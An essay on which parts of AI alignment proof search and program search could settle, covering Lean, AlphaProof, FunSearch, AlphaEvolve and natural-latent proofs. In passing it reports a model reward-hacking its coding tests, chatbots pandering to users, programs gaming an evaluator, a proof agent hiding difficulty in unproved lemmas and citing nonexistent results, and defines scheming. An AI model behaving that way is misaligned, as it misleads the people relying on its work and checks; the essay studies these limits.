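# Proof search and program search on the formalizable parts of AI alignment

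## The question, and what makes a problem checkable

Proof search and program search are two ways of using AI to find answers that a computer can check. In proof search, an AI system such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof looks for a formal proof of a mathematical statement, and a much simpler program confirms or rejects every step. In program search, a system such as Google DeepMind's FunSearch or AlphaEvolve writes many versions of a computer program and keeps those that do best on a numerical score. Both methods depend on a checker, an automatic procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate answer. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. If a machine can search for anything a checker can recognise, which parts of alignment could AI safety researchers hand to it?

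Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Definitions vary, but a common one, given in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, covers an AI's goals, values and behaviours. The survey adds that current research deals in practice only with behaviour, because scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have. Alignment is difficult partly because developers don't specify a language model's behaviour line by line. They choose a training signal, and training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model does well on that signal. Where the signal differs from what the developers intend, the model can learn behaviour they didn't want. Training a chatbot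 on its users' approval can teach it to pander to their opinions. In another case that the survey describes, an AI system found weaknesses in the scoring of its programming work, wrote "let's hack", and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well in a way the designer of the score did not intend. Other parts of alignment are barely technical. People disagree about how AI should behave, and more computing won't resolve that disagreement. The question of what a search could settle therefore needs a separate answer for each part of the problem.

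### Proof assistants and scores

Some checkers give a yes or a no. One example is a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The user writes both the statement and the proof (van Doorn, 2024, *The internals of Lean*). An automated theorem prover takes only the statement and either finds a proof or fails. AlphaProof combines the two. An AI system writes the proofs, and a proof assistant checks them.

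A formal proof must meet a stricter standard than any human referee applies. The mathematician Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, which takes so many steps that people generally leave the checking to a computer. The most popular proof assistant among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its mathematical library, mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, and a new proof can use any of them.

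A complete Lean theorem can be three lines long:

```lean
theorem never_overspends (budget spent : Nat) :
    0 ≤ budget - spent := by
  omega
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces two arbitrary natural numbers, `budget` and `spent`. The second line is the claim that the budget minus the amount spent is at least zero. The third calls `omega`, a tactic, which is a program that constructs proofs, in this case about whole-number arithmetic. `omega` must write out any proof it finds in full in Lean's basic language, and this record goes to the kernel, the small core of the proof assistant that does the final checking. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel only checks such records, so a bug in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass.

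The same protection applies when a neural network replaces `omega`, and this is much of the appeal of proof search. As ammkrn writes in *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a reader who wants to believe a proof can ignore possible bugs in the search and rely on the kernel. Lean's kernel is also small enough for other developers to write their own version and check the same proofs independently.

The kernel accepts `never_overspends`, and the theorem is true, but it does not establish what its name suggests, that spending never exceeds the budget. Lean's type of natural numbers, `Nat`, has no negative numbers, and subtraction on it stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The theorem therefore holds for any two natural numbers, including a budget of 3 and a spend of 5. The kernel checks the proof using the definitions, and the intention behind the name plays no part.

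Lean's developers distinguish whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and their guidance on validating proofs describes a series of increasingly strict checks. Tick marks in the editor show that the kernel accepted the proof, given everything the file imports. A further command lists the axioms the proof rests on, which exposes any use of `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The strictest check is for proofs that may be deliberately misleading, among which the developers include AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. A person writes the statement in a trusted file, and a tool called comparator replays the proof through the kernel and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. This check still assumes that Lean's logic is sound, that the kernel implements it correctly, that comparator and its sandbox work, and that the person wrote the trusted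 statement correctly. Most of these assumptions concern Lean itself, and its many users test them daily, but each new problem needs a new statement, which could be wrong.

The other kind of checker ranks candidates with a scoring function, which takes a candidate and returns a number that the search tries to improve. Wei's example is the problem of finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of unit size. A candidate is a list of positions and angles. The scoring program tests whether any hexagons overlap or stick out, then returns the size of the outer hexagon. In AlphaEvolve, the user typically supplies the scoring function, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the evaluator. The system repeatedly alters its better programs and scores the results.

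A score is more useful to a search than a pass-or-fail verdict because it shows which of two bad packings is better, while a rejection doesn't show how close an attempt came. Wei lists graded scoring among five properties that make a task easy to train an AI on. The other four are that everyone agrees what a good solution is, that checking takes seconds, that many checks can run at once, and that the result closely tracks the real quality of the solution. However, a score alone doesn't show whether the best packing found so far is the best possible. Scores are also hard to design. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, describes months of effort spent discovering the constraints that would steer the system toward valid solutions. Some candidate programs raised their score by returning an unexpected type of value that the evaluation function wrongly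 rewarded.

### Three conditions

Proof search or program search can settle a problem only if people can state it precisely, as a formal statement or a computable score. There must also be a checker fast enough to run on a great many candidates, and passing it must mean what people want it to mean. These conditions are close to an old division in safety engineering between specification, verification and validation, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute uses to organise its account of how to build trustworthy systems. Specification defines the behaviour people want, verification assesses whether the system meets the specification, and validation assesses whether the specification serves the needs of users, developers or society. A proof kernel cannot do validation, because that requires comparing a formal specification with informal needs.

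A spending limit for an AI agent meets all three conditions. Suppose an agent that shops on a user's behalf can pay only by sending requests to a small guard program. Let *B* be the budget, *s* the total paid so far and *a* the amount of the next request, all in whole cents. The guard starts with *s* = 0. If *s* + *a* ≤ *B*, it makes the payment and the total becomes *s* + *a*; otherwise it refuses, and the total stays at *s*. The requirement is that *s* ≤ *B* after every possible sequence of requests. The proof is a short induction. The total starts at zero, which is within the budget, and each request keeps it there, because the guard either tests the new total first or leaves the old one alone. Lean can check this argument, and the theorem compares the total with the budget directly, so it avoids the fault in `never_overspends`. The theorem also covers every request the agent could send,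 so nobody has to understand the neural network that produces them.

The guarantee still has limits. It covers the guard as described in Lean, and the program that handles the money has to match that description. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an essay by people who build such proofs, describes several ways a correct proof can fail to establish what was intended. The proof may assume that the code terminates. The version in the proof assistant may be simpler than the original and omit the part that contains the bugs. The program also depends on a compiler and a chip, and a proof that covered their behaviour too would need a statement so long that reviewing it would be a problem in itself. The agent must also have no other way to pay. Even then, the theorem covers only the spending limit, and an agent that stays within its budget can still spend the money on things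 the user never wanted.

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to give honest and useful answers, and scores it by the average rating that users give its replies. A computer can calculate this score exactly and at once. But a high score doesn't guarantee honest and useful answers, because users also reward agreement with their own opinions. A more careful score would match the developer's aim more closely, but still not fully. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, give a general reason for this. Nobody can measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI directly, because that would mean deploying it where it could do serious harm and watching what it did. Researchers instead use proxies, such as honesty evaluations, experiments on weaker models, and probes that read a network's internal state, and then judge how far the results apply to the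 system they care about. A search against a proxy will improve the proxy, but researchers still have to judge whether alignment has improved too.

The decision to release a new model fails earlier, because nobody can write it down as a problem for a checker. Bowkis and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute describe the assessment such a decision would need, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, and no one knows how to express that as a property of a network's weights. Combining the evidence is no easier. Suppose three tests each have a one-in-ten chance of missing a scheming model. The chance that all three miss it is one in a thousand if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they share a single blind spot. A computer can calculate either figure, but the actual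 chance depends on how far the tests' weaknesses overlap, and nobody has a formula for that.

Bowkis and colleagues call tasks without clear evaluation criteria fuzzy, and contrast them with crisp tasks such as proving a mathematical result. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, because a human reviewer cannot then replace the missing checker. How much of alignment research fits this description is debatable. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is fairly optimistic about empirical work, because it looks like normal science, which humanity has a good record of evaluating. The essay is more worried about conceptual work, whose evaluation ultimately depends on people thinking about it. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that empirical work is less crisp than it looks, since even an automated search for a model's faults involves choices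 about which behaviours to look for, how to construct the test and how to interpret the result.

### Candidate subproblems

Three kinds of problem are most likely to meet the conditions. One is proving verification conditions, which are logical formulas from software engineering whose truth guarantees that a program meets its specification. For the spending guard, one such formula would be that if *s* ≤ *B* and *s* + *a* ≤ *B*, then the new total is at most *B*. That one is trivial, but real programs often produce formulas that existing automatic provers cannot prove, and people must then write long proofs by hand. *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (2026) calls the automated proof of these formulas a primary bottleneck in program verification.

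Conjectures about agents belong to agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents, goals, beliefs and abstractions are. One open question is when two observers of the same world must arrive at concepts that translate into each other. Once researchers have fixed the definitions, a proof assistant can check an answer, but not whether the definitions describe any real AI system.

A circuit hypothesis is a proposal that a particular part of a neural network is the mechanism behind one of the network's behaviours. Researchers can test it by disabling the rest of the network and scoring how much of the behaviour survives. A high score is evidence that the part is enough to produce the behaviour on the inputs tested, which is a weaker claim than that the hypothesis explains the behaviour correctly. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) makes the same point about algorithm-finding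 and proof-writing systems in general, where a pass supports the claim that a candidate satisfies the stated constraints but does not automatically amount to an explanation of a mechanism.

Some people would prefer to give this work to narrow systems, which are trained for and capable of only one kind of task. Proving theorems requires no knowledge of people or the physical world. *Squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal logic narrow AI* proposes a model that learns by trying to prove or disprove random formal statements, using definitions but no proofs from humans. Such a model could work on questions about what a given program will do, with little information about human psychology or even the processor it runs on. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant also ask for more research on safe systems that do not model humans, partly because a good psychological model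 makes manipulation easier. They count theorem proving among the tasks that need no such model. But they admit that its usefulness is unclear, because someone must still turn a vague wish about the world into a correct specification, and they find it hard to see how to automate that step without modelling humans.

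## How proof search and program search work, and their record in mathematics

### AlphaProof and the search for proofs

People usually build a Lean proof one tactic at a time. After each tactic, Lean displays the available facts and the remaining goals, and the proof ends when no goals remain. AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), treats this as a one-player game. Its design follows AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and Go. The position is Lean's current list of facts and goals, and a move is a tactic written as text. Each move loses one point, so shorter proofs score higher.

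Some tactics split a goal into several, and AlphaProof must then prove all of them. For example, a tactic can split "*Q* and *P*" into two separate goals, *Q* and *P*. If one takes two more tactics to prove and the other takes five, the score from that point is −5, because only the longer branch counts. Adding the branches would give −7. This rule encourages the system to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

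A neural network with 3 billion parameters takes the current state of the proof and outputs a list of tactics to try, with an estimate of how many more tactics the proof will need. The developers first trained it on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in mathlib.

The main stage of training needed far more problems than people had ever written in Lean, so the developers used autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand, and the developers trained a version of Google's Gemini language model on these and further examples. The model then produced about 80 million Lean translations of about 1 million problems. The translations were often wrong. On a test of 50 representative olympiad problems, the final translator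 got 60% right overall, but only a third of those in combinatorics.

These errors did little harm to the training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. The system picked one of the two at random for each attempt, and Lean could check either a proof or a disproof.

On each attempt AlphaProof explores a tree of positions. From any position it picks the tactic *a* with the highest value of

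*Q*(*a*) + *c* · *π*(*a*) · √*N* / (*n*(*a*) + 1)

Here *Q*(*a*) is higher when the tactic seems to lead to a shorter proof, and *π*(*a*) is the probability the network assigns to the tactic. *N* counts all visits to tactics from this position, *n*(*a*) counts visits to this tactic, and *c* controls how much the search explores. A proof that needs *k* more tactics gets *Q* = *γ* to the power *k* − 1, where *γ* is below 1.

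Suppose *γ* is 0.9, *c* is 1, and the search has tried tactic A sixteen times and tactic B never. A seems to need 11 steps, so its *Q* is about 0.35, and B seems to need 13, which gives 0.28. The network gives A a probability of 80% and B 20%. A's total is then 0.35 + 0.8 × 4/17, or about 0.54, while B's is 0.28 + 0.2 × 4, or 1.08. The search tries B next, despite B's lower probability, because it hasn't tried B before. Lean runs the tactic, the network assesses the new position, and the search updates its estimates for every position on the path back to the start.

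When the search finds a proof or disproof that Lean accepts, the system adds its steps to the training data and discards failed attempts. As the network gets better at choosing tactics, the search solves harder problems, and those solutions train the network further. This is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a reward, and no person has to judge the proofs. The main run used Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 chips for 20 days. Translating the problems took another 100,000 TPU-days.

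For each of the hardest problems, a language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and lemmas that might help. A copy of AlphaProof then trains further on these variants and the original problem. Hubert and colleagues measured how much this extra computing helped on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, and the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates.

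| Average computing per problem | Olympiad problems proved | Putnam problems proved |
|---|---|---|
| Search only, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search only, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The olympiad set leaves out geometry because mathlib lacked the material for it. With the most compute, AlphaProof proved about three quarters of the number theory problems but only a fifth of the combinatorics problems.

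At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days. It failed to solve the other two, both in combinatorics. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and together the two systems scored 28 out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. Experts translated all five non-geometry problem statements into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers and AlphaProof refuted most of the wrong ones. A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think and a model from OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard.

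### FunSearch and the cap set problem

FunSearch repeatedly alters and scores programs, and it can start from a trivial one. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used it on the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, and this example makes the process easy to follow.

The cap set problem concerns strings of *n* digits in which every digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three different strings form a line if, in every position, their digits are either all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of strings that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one. For *n* = 2, the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. It cannot also include 02, because 00, 01 and 02 form a line. Mathematicians know the maximum size only up to *n* = 6.

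For *n* = 8 there are 6,561 strings. The researchers wrote a fixed skeleton that builds a cap set greedily, by giving every string a priority and then repeatedly adding the highest-priority string that doesn't complete a line. FunSearch changes only the function that sets the priorities. At the start, this function gives every string the same priority. If the skeleton breaks ties in dictionary order, it selects exactly the strings made of 0s and 1s, because any string containing a 2 forms a line with two earlier strings, one with its 2s changed to 0s and one with its 2s changed to 1s. The first score is the number of strings selected, 2⁸ = 256.

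FunSearch then picks two of the programs it has kept, favouring high scores and short code, and puts them in a prompt in order of score. Below them it adds the heading of a new version, and the language model writes the body. The evaluator runs the resulting program. It discards any program that crashes, takes too long or produces something invalid, and records the size of the cap set for the rest. FunSearch keeps several separate populations, called islands, to stop the search from getting stuck on one mediocre idea. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

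After about a million samples, FunSearch found a priority function that produces a cap set of 512 strings, larger than any previously known in eight dimensions. Only 4 of 140 runs reached that size. Checking the result is trivial by comparison. For any two strings, exactly one third string completes their line, so a computer can go through all 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third string is never in the set. This proves that a cap set of 512 exists, but not that 512 is the maximum.

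Because the answer is a program, people can read it. The researchers noticed that the priority of a string depended on whether the same digit appeared at matching distances from its two ends, and they used this to work out a description of the set by hand. Reading the code helped even more on a related problem, which asks how fast *c*ₙ, the size of the largest cap set in dimension *n*, grows as *n* increases. Mathematicians measure this growth by the limit of the *n*th root of *c*ₙ. FunSearch found an object that raised the lower bound on this limit from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The program that built the object treated the digits symmetrically in four groups of three, so the researchers restricted the search to symmetrical objects, and the bound rose to 2.2202. The best upper bound is still much higher, at 2.756.

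Romera-Paredes and colleagues also used FunSearch to write rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. On simulated sets of 100,000 items, FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% more for a standard rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it. They considered theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because it was unclear how to give a partial proof a useful score.

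### Evolving a program that searches

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can rewrite a whole file of several hundred lines in any programming language, whereas FunSearch changed one function of 10 to 20 lines. It also works with thousands of samples instead of FunSearch's millions, partly because it uses stronger language models and gives them more information about the problem.

A larger difference is that FunSearch's programs build an object directly, whereas AlphaEvolve's programs search for one in the standard set-up that Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner describe in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. Building directly requires a call to a language model for each new object, which takes a lot of computation, and an ordinary search can try millions of small changes to a list of numbers in the time one call takes. AlphaEvolve therefore gives each program the best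 object so far and a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve on it, and scores the program by the best object it finds. One call to the language model can then lead to millions of trials. Early in a run, the programs that do best tend to make large changes, and later ones make fine adjustments. The drawback is that people can learn little from the programs, although they can still study the final object.

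AlphaEvolve can also search for a general pattern. In this mode, the evaluator tests each program on many sizes of the same problem, so constructions that work for all of them score higher.

The four mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some of them already solved. It matched the best known result on most, improved on several and fell short on others. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most. One improvement concerned a constant in an inequality about functions. Earlier work had placed the constant between 1.28 and 1.50992, and AlphaEvolve found functions that lowered the upper bound. This cost only a few dollars with a cheap language model.

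The pattern-finding mode did well on Kakeya sets, sets of points that contain a line in every direction. Mathematicians want the smallest ones, here in a finite space with *p* points along each axis, where *p* is prime. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most ¼*p*³ + ⅞*p*² − ⅛ points for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For *p* = 5, that is at most 53 of the 125 points. The best earlier formula had the same two leading terms but gave the remaining terms less precisely. A good score on many primes does not prove that a construction works for all of them, so Deep Think wrote a proof and AlphaProof translated it into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians checked it by hand.

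AlphaEvolve did worse on a related two-dimensional problem about Nikodym sets. In a plane with *q*² points, the known construction leaves out roughly *q*√*q* of them, and leaving out more is better. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only about *q* log *q*. The mathematicians then ran it again and told it that the better size was possible, but not how to reach it. It immediately found much better constructions and eventually matched the known result. They also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it.

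The choice of score mattered too. For a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch each other, a score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better and faster than the obvious score, the number of touching pairs. This is because the distance-based score can improve before any new pair touches. The mathematicians judged that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were already within reach but would have taken people too long, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

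### Open problems and a simpler agent

Most of AlphaProof's early successes were on competition problems, which already had solutions. In May 2026 Google DeepMind reported a test on unsolved problems in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes AlphaProof Nexus, a set of agents that combine a general language model with Lean. In the basic agent, the model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes a proof sketch with `sorry` in place of the missing parts. Lean checks whether the sketch compiles. If it doesn't, Lean returns an error message and the model tries again. If an attempt ends with gaps, the model adds a note on what it learned, and the next attempt starts from there.

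The full agent can also send a gap in a sketch to AlphaProof, which may prove it, disprove it or fail, and it keeps a population of sketches, as AlphaEvolve does with programs. Maintaining this population requires scoring the sketches, but Lean only accepts or rejects a proof. A cheaper language model therefore compares sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the agent turns the comparisons into ratings like those used in chess. The ratings only decide where the search goes next, so a bad rating can waste money but can't cause a false proof to be accepted.

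One of the problems, number 125 in a catalogue of open questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, shows how the language model and AlphaProof work together. It had been open since 1996. Let *A* be the numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and *B* the numbers that do so in base 4. The question is whether the sums of a number from *A* and a number from *B* make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers, however far one counts. In the run that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe, the language model answered no and wrote a proof sketch with four lemmas. AlphaProof proved three of them in ten minutes. The model then broke the argument for the fourth into smaller steps, and AlphaProof proved the rest on the next call.

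The researchers ran the full agent on all 353 Erdős problems that volunteers had written in Lean, and it solved 9. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which Gemini had translated into Lean. Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars in computing, not counting the money spent on the 344 that the agent failed to solve. The researchers had to run it on all 353 to find out which ones it could solve.

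Afterwards the researchers gave the same nine problems to the basic agent, and it solved all of them. The full agent cost between a half and a fifth as much on two of the harder problems, but about twice as much on most of the others. AlphaProof on its own solved none of the nine, nor did the basic agent with smaller language models. A strong general model with access to a checker could therefore do most of what had seemed to require specialised training. The comparison cannot show which agent solves more problems overall, because it included only problems that the full agent had already solved.

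The full agent often failed by moving the whole difficulty of a problem into one helper lemma, which restated the problem in slightly different words, and leaving that lemma unproved. It did this even when its instructions told it not to. Other sketches relied on lemmas that the agent described as known results from the literature but that did not exist. A reviewer might have missed either fault in an ordinary written proof, but in Lean the `sorry` that stands in for a missing proof stays visible until somebody removes it.

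### The record in late 2026

Progress after May was very fast. On 1 August OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science with formal proofs, according to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), an account of the release by the software company noze. On 8 September OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. The agents showed that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", and Quanta Magazine reports that Lean has checked the result.

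The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeros of a function closely connected to the distribution of the prime numbers. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude, the company's language model, to attempt it. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) recounts that Claude failed but improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis, which he had found by working with Claude. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof's 17 million lines of Lean probably exceed all the Lean code that people have ever written.

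Alpöge did not publish an ordinary paper. His attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Mathematicians nevertheless accepted the proof within a day, because they could check it without reading it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes the checks. The statement was already in mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof. Two independent tools, one of them comparator, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches mathlib's statement exactly. Several checkers in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false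 proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by a human author, Alessandro Masullo, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a digest of the reactions, describes both events and compares how people used the AI systems. Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, while OpenAI got most of the 377 results it released in October from a single prompt each. These systems differ greatly from AlphaProof's small network and tree search, but whether any of them counts as narrow is a separate question.

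### From mathematics to alignment

Given this record, the search itself is unlikely to be the obstacle when a part of alignment has a precise statement and a sound checker. Search will still fail on some well-posed problems, as it did on most of the Erdős problems in May, but a researcher with such a problem in alignment now has good reason to try it.

The value of an unreadable proof depends on what the researcher wants. To guarantee that a guard program never lets an agent overspend, a proof of 17 million lines would be enough, provided that people can read the theorem. Researchers in agent foundations want understanding, and a proof that nobody can follow would settle a conjecture but teach them little. Program search finds examples, so it could find an input on which a safety measure fails, but a long search that finds none does not prove that none exists.

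People supplied the question in all the main results. Experts wrote the olympiad statements, users wrote AlphaEvolve's evaluators, and the Riemann hypothesis was 167 years old when Alpöge proved it. Even autoformalization begins with a problem that a mathematician has already made precise. Nobody has yet defined honesty or the absence of scheming that precisely, and no result in mathematics shows that a machine could.

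Search can expose a badly posed question, however. Tsoukalas and colleagues found their agents useful for detecting errors in formal statements, since a surprising proof can reveal that a statement is not the one people meant. When their agent solved a real-number version of a problem by the mathematician Ben Green, Green could tell them that he had meant complex numbers. Before attempting a conjecture about an integer sequence, the agent had to show that the formal definition produced the first few terms listed in the encyclopedia. Developers could test a definition of honesty in a similar way, on answers that everyone agrees are honest or dishonest. But they would need the definition most for an AI system whose answers people can no longer judge, and they would have no agreed examples of those answers to test it on.

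## Machine-checked proofs in the theory of agents

Researchers in agent foundations write their own definitions and conjectures, so parts of the field already have the precise statements that proof search needs. One such conjecture concerns natural latents, variables that could let two minds translate their concepts into each other's. David Lorell, John Wentworth and several others had been trying to prove it for more than a year. In August 2026 Lorell published a Lean proof, which he produced with general-purpose language models.

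### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same world and make the same predictions about it. Each explains the observations with latents, quantities that a model uses but nobody observes directly. Two models can agree on every prediction and still have completely different latents, so Bob may have nothing that matches Alice's concepts. Wentworth and Lorell want to know when a match is guaranteed, for pairs that include humans and AI systems.

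Their answer rests on two conditions. Under mediation, a latent accounts for everything the observations have in common, so anyone who knows the latent learns nothing about one observation from another. Under redundancy, leaving out any one observation loses no information about the latent. A latent that meets both conditions is natural. Their example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two distant parts of the gas have the same temperature, so either part is enough to determine it, and once it is known, the molecules in one part give no further information about those in the other.

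If Alice's latent is natural, she can be sure that Bob's latent contains all the information about the observations that hers does, as long as his satisfies mediation. The information in Alice's latent is present in both parts of the gas, and Bob's latent must contain everything the two parts share. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use all the observations except one as his latent, because that always satisfies mediation. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so her latent must satisfy redundancy.

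Real examples meet these conditions only approximately, so the theory measures the errors in bits. For two observations *X* and *Y* and a latent *V*, the total stochastic error is

*S*(*V*) = *I*(*X*; *Y* | *V*) + *I*(*V*; *X* | *Y*) + *I*(*V*; *Y* | *X*)

The first term is the mediation error, the amount of information *X* still gives about *Y* when *V* is known. The second is the amount of information *X* adds about *V* when *Y* is known, and the third is the same with *X* and *Y* exchanged. If all three are small, *V* is an approximate stochastic natural latent.

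Such a latent can contain any amount of irrelevant noise. If Alice adds the result of an unrelated coin flip to the temperature, none of the three errors changes. A deterministic natural latent excludes the noise, because each observation must come close to fixing its value. For a function *G* of *X* and *Y*, the total deterministic error is

*D*(*G*) = *I*(*X*; *Y* | *G*) + *H*(*G* | *X*) + *H*(*G* | *Y*)

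where *H*(*G* | *X*) is the uncertainty that remains about *G* after someone has seen *X*.

Suppose two people each flip the same biased coin 1,000 times. The bias satisfies mediation exactly and nearly satisfies redundancy, since the second person's flips add only about half a bit of information about the bias beyond what the first person's flips provide. However, neither person can work out the bias to ten decimal places, so it is far from deterministic. Rounding it to one decimal place makes it much easier for both people to arrive at the same value, but also discards some of what the two sets of flips have in common, which raises the mediation error.

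The conjecture is that a good compromise always exists. It states that there is a constant *C* such that every pair *X* and *Y* with finitely many values has a function *G* for which

*D*(*G*) ≤ *C* · *S*(*V*) for every latent *V*

The same *C* must work for every pair. The claim is easy to prove when the stochastic error is exactly zero, because the possible values of *X* and *Y* then fall into separate blocks. *X* and *Y* are independent within each block, and *G* can be the label of the block.

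Wentworth and Lorell wanted the conjecture because deterministic latents give much cleaner theorems. Their guarantee for Alice and Bob also assumes that the two agents' latents are related only through the observations. This holds automatically if Alice's latent is a function of the observations, but otherwise every result needs a caveat, which they called ugly and confusing when they announced a later version of the paper. Deterministic natural latents are also approximately unique, according to an earlier post, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*. Stochastic latents are more general and easier to look for in data. If the conjecture were true, researchers could look for stochastic latents and prove theorems about deterministic ones.

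### A proof that failed

In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof and suggested that a factor of 2 or 3 would be fine. In August they published their own, with a factor of about 9, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They had spent most of the four months on it, and they expected basically all their later work on natural latents to build on the result.

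The proof began by replacing *V* with a new latent, drawn at random using only the information in *Y*. This makes one redundancy error zero, because *X* adds no information about the new latent once *Y* is known. A separate post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, argued that the other redundancy error could grow only by a limited factor. Its argument shrank the relevant probabilities until all the errors were tiny, then replaced the usual measure of error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with a squared distance that follows the rules of ordinary geometry.

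That replacement is accurate only when the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities is close to 1 for every outcome. The shrinking multiplies both probabilities of a rare outcome by the same number, so it leaves their ratio unchanged. If one distribution makes the outcome 100 times as likely as the other does, the true divergence remains about 2.2 times the approximate one, however small both divergences become. This factor grows without limit as the ratio increases.

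Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake in October 2025 while studying the proof in the hope of improving its factor. Gillen and Harwood (2026) recall in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that the mistake took about 20 hours of work to find and several more days to verify. Numerical counterexamples had turned up earlier. Wentworth and Lorell had seen some and dismissed them as rounding errors, and either Gillen or Harwood spent a full day looking for a bug in the code before reconsidering. With Lorell's help, Gillen and Harwood strengthened their counterexamples to show that the error could grow by any factor, so no larger constant would fix the step.

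A proof assistant would have rejected this step, because the step requires a proven bound on the approximation error and no such bound exists. Without a proof assistant, the mistake went unnoticed for about two months, and by then Wentworth and Lorell had rewritten their paper to use the result. By the end of October, Lorell (2025) had repaired the resampling argument for a different measure of error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the original conjecture was open again.

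Gillen and Harwood still believed it. They searched by computer for pairs *X* and *Y* on which deterministic latents do especially badly. When each variable had two possible values, the best deterministic error was never more than about 1.82 times the best stochastic error. With three values, the largest reliable ratios were around 1.79, though their optimiser often got stuck on poor solutions.

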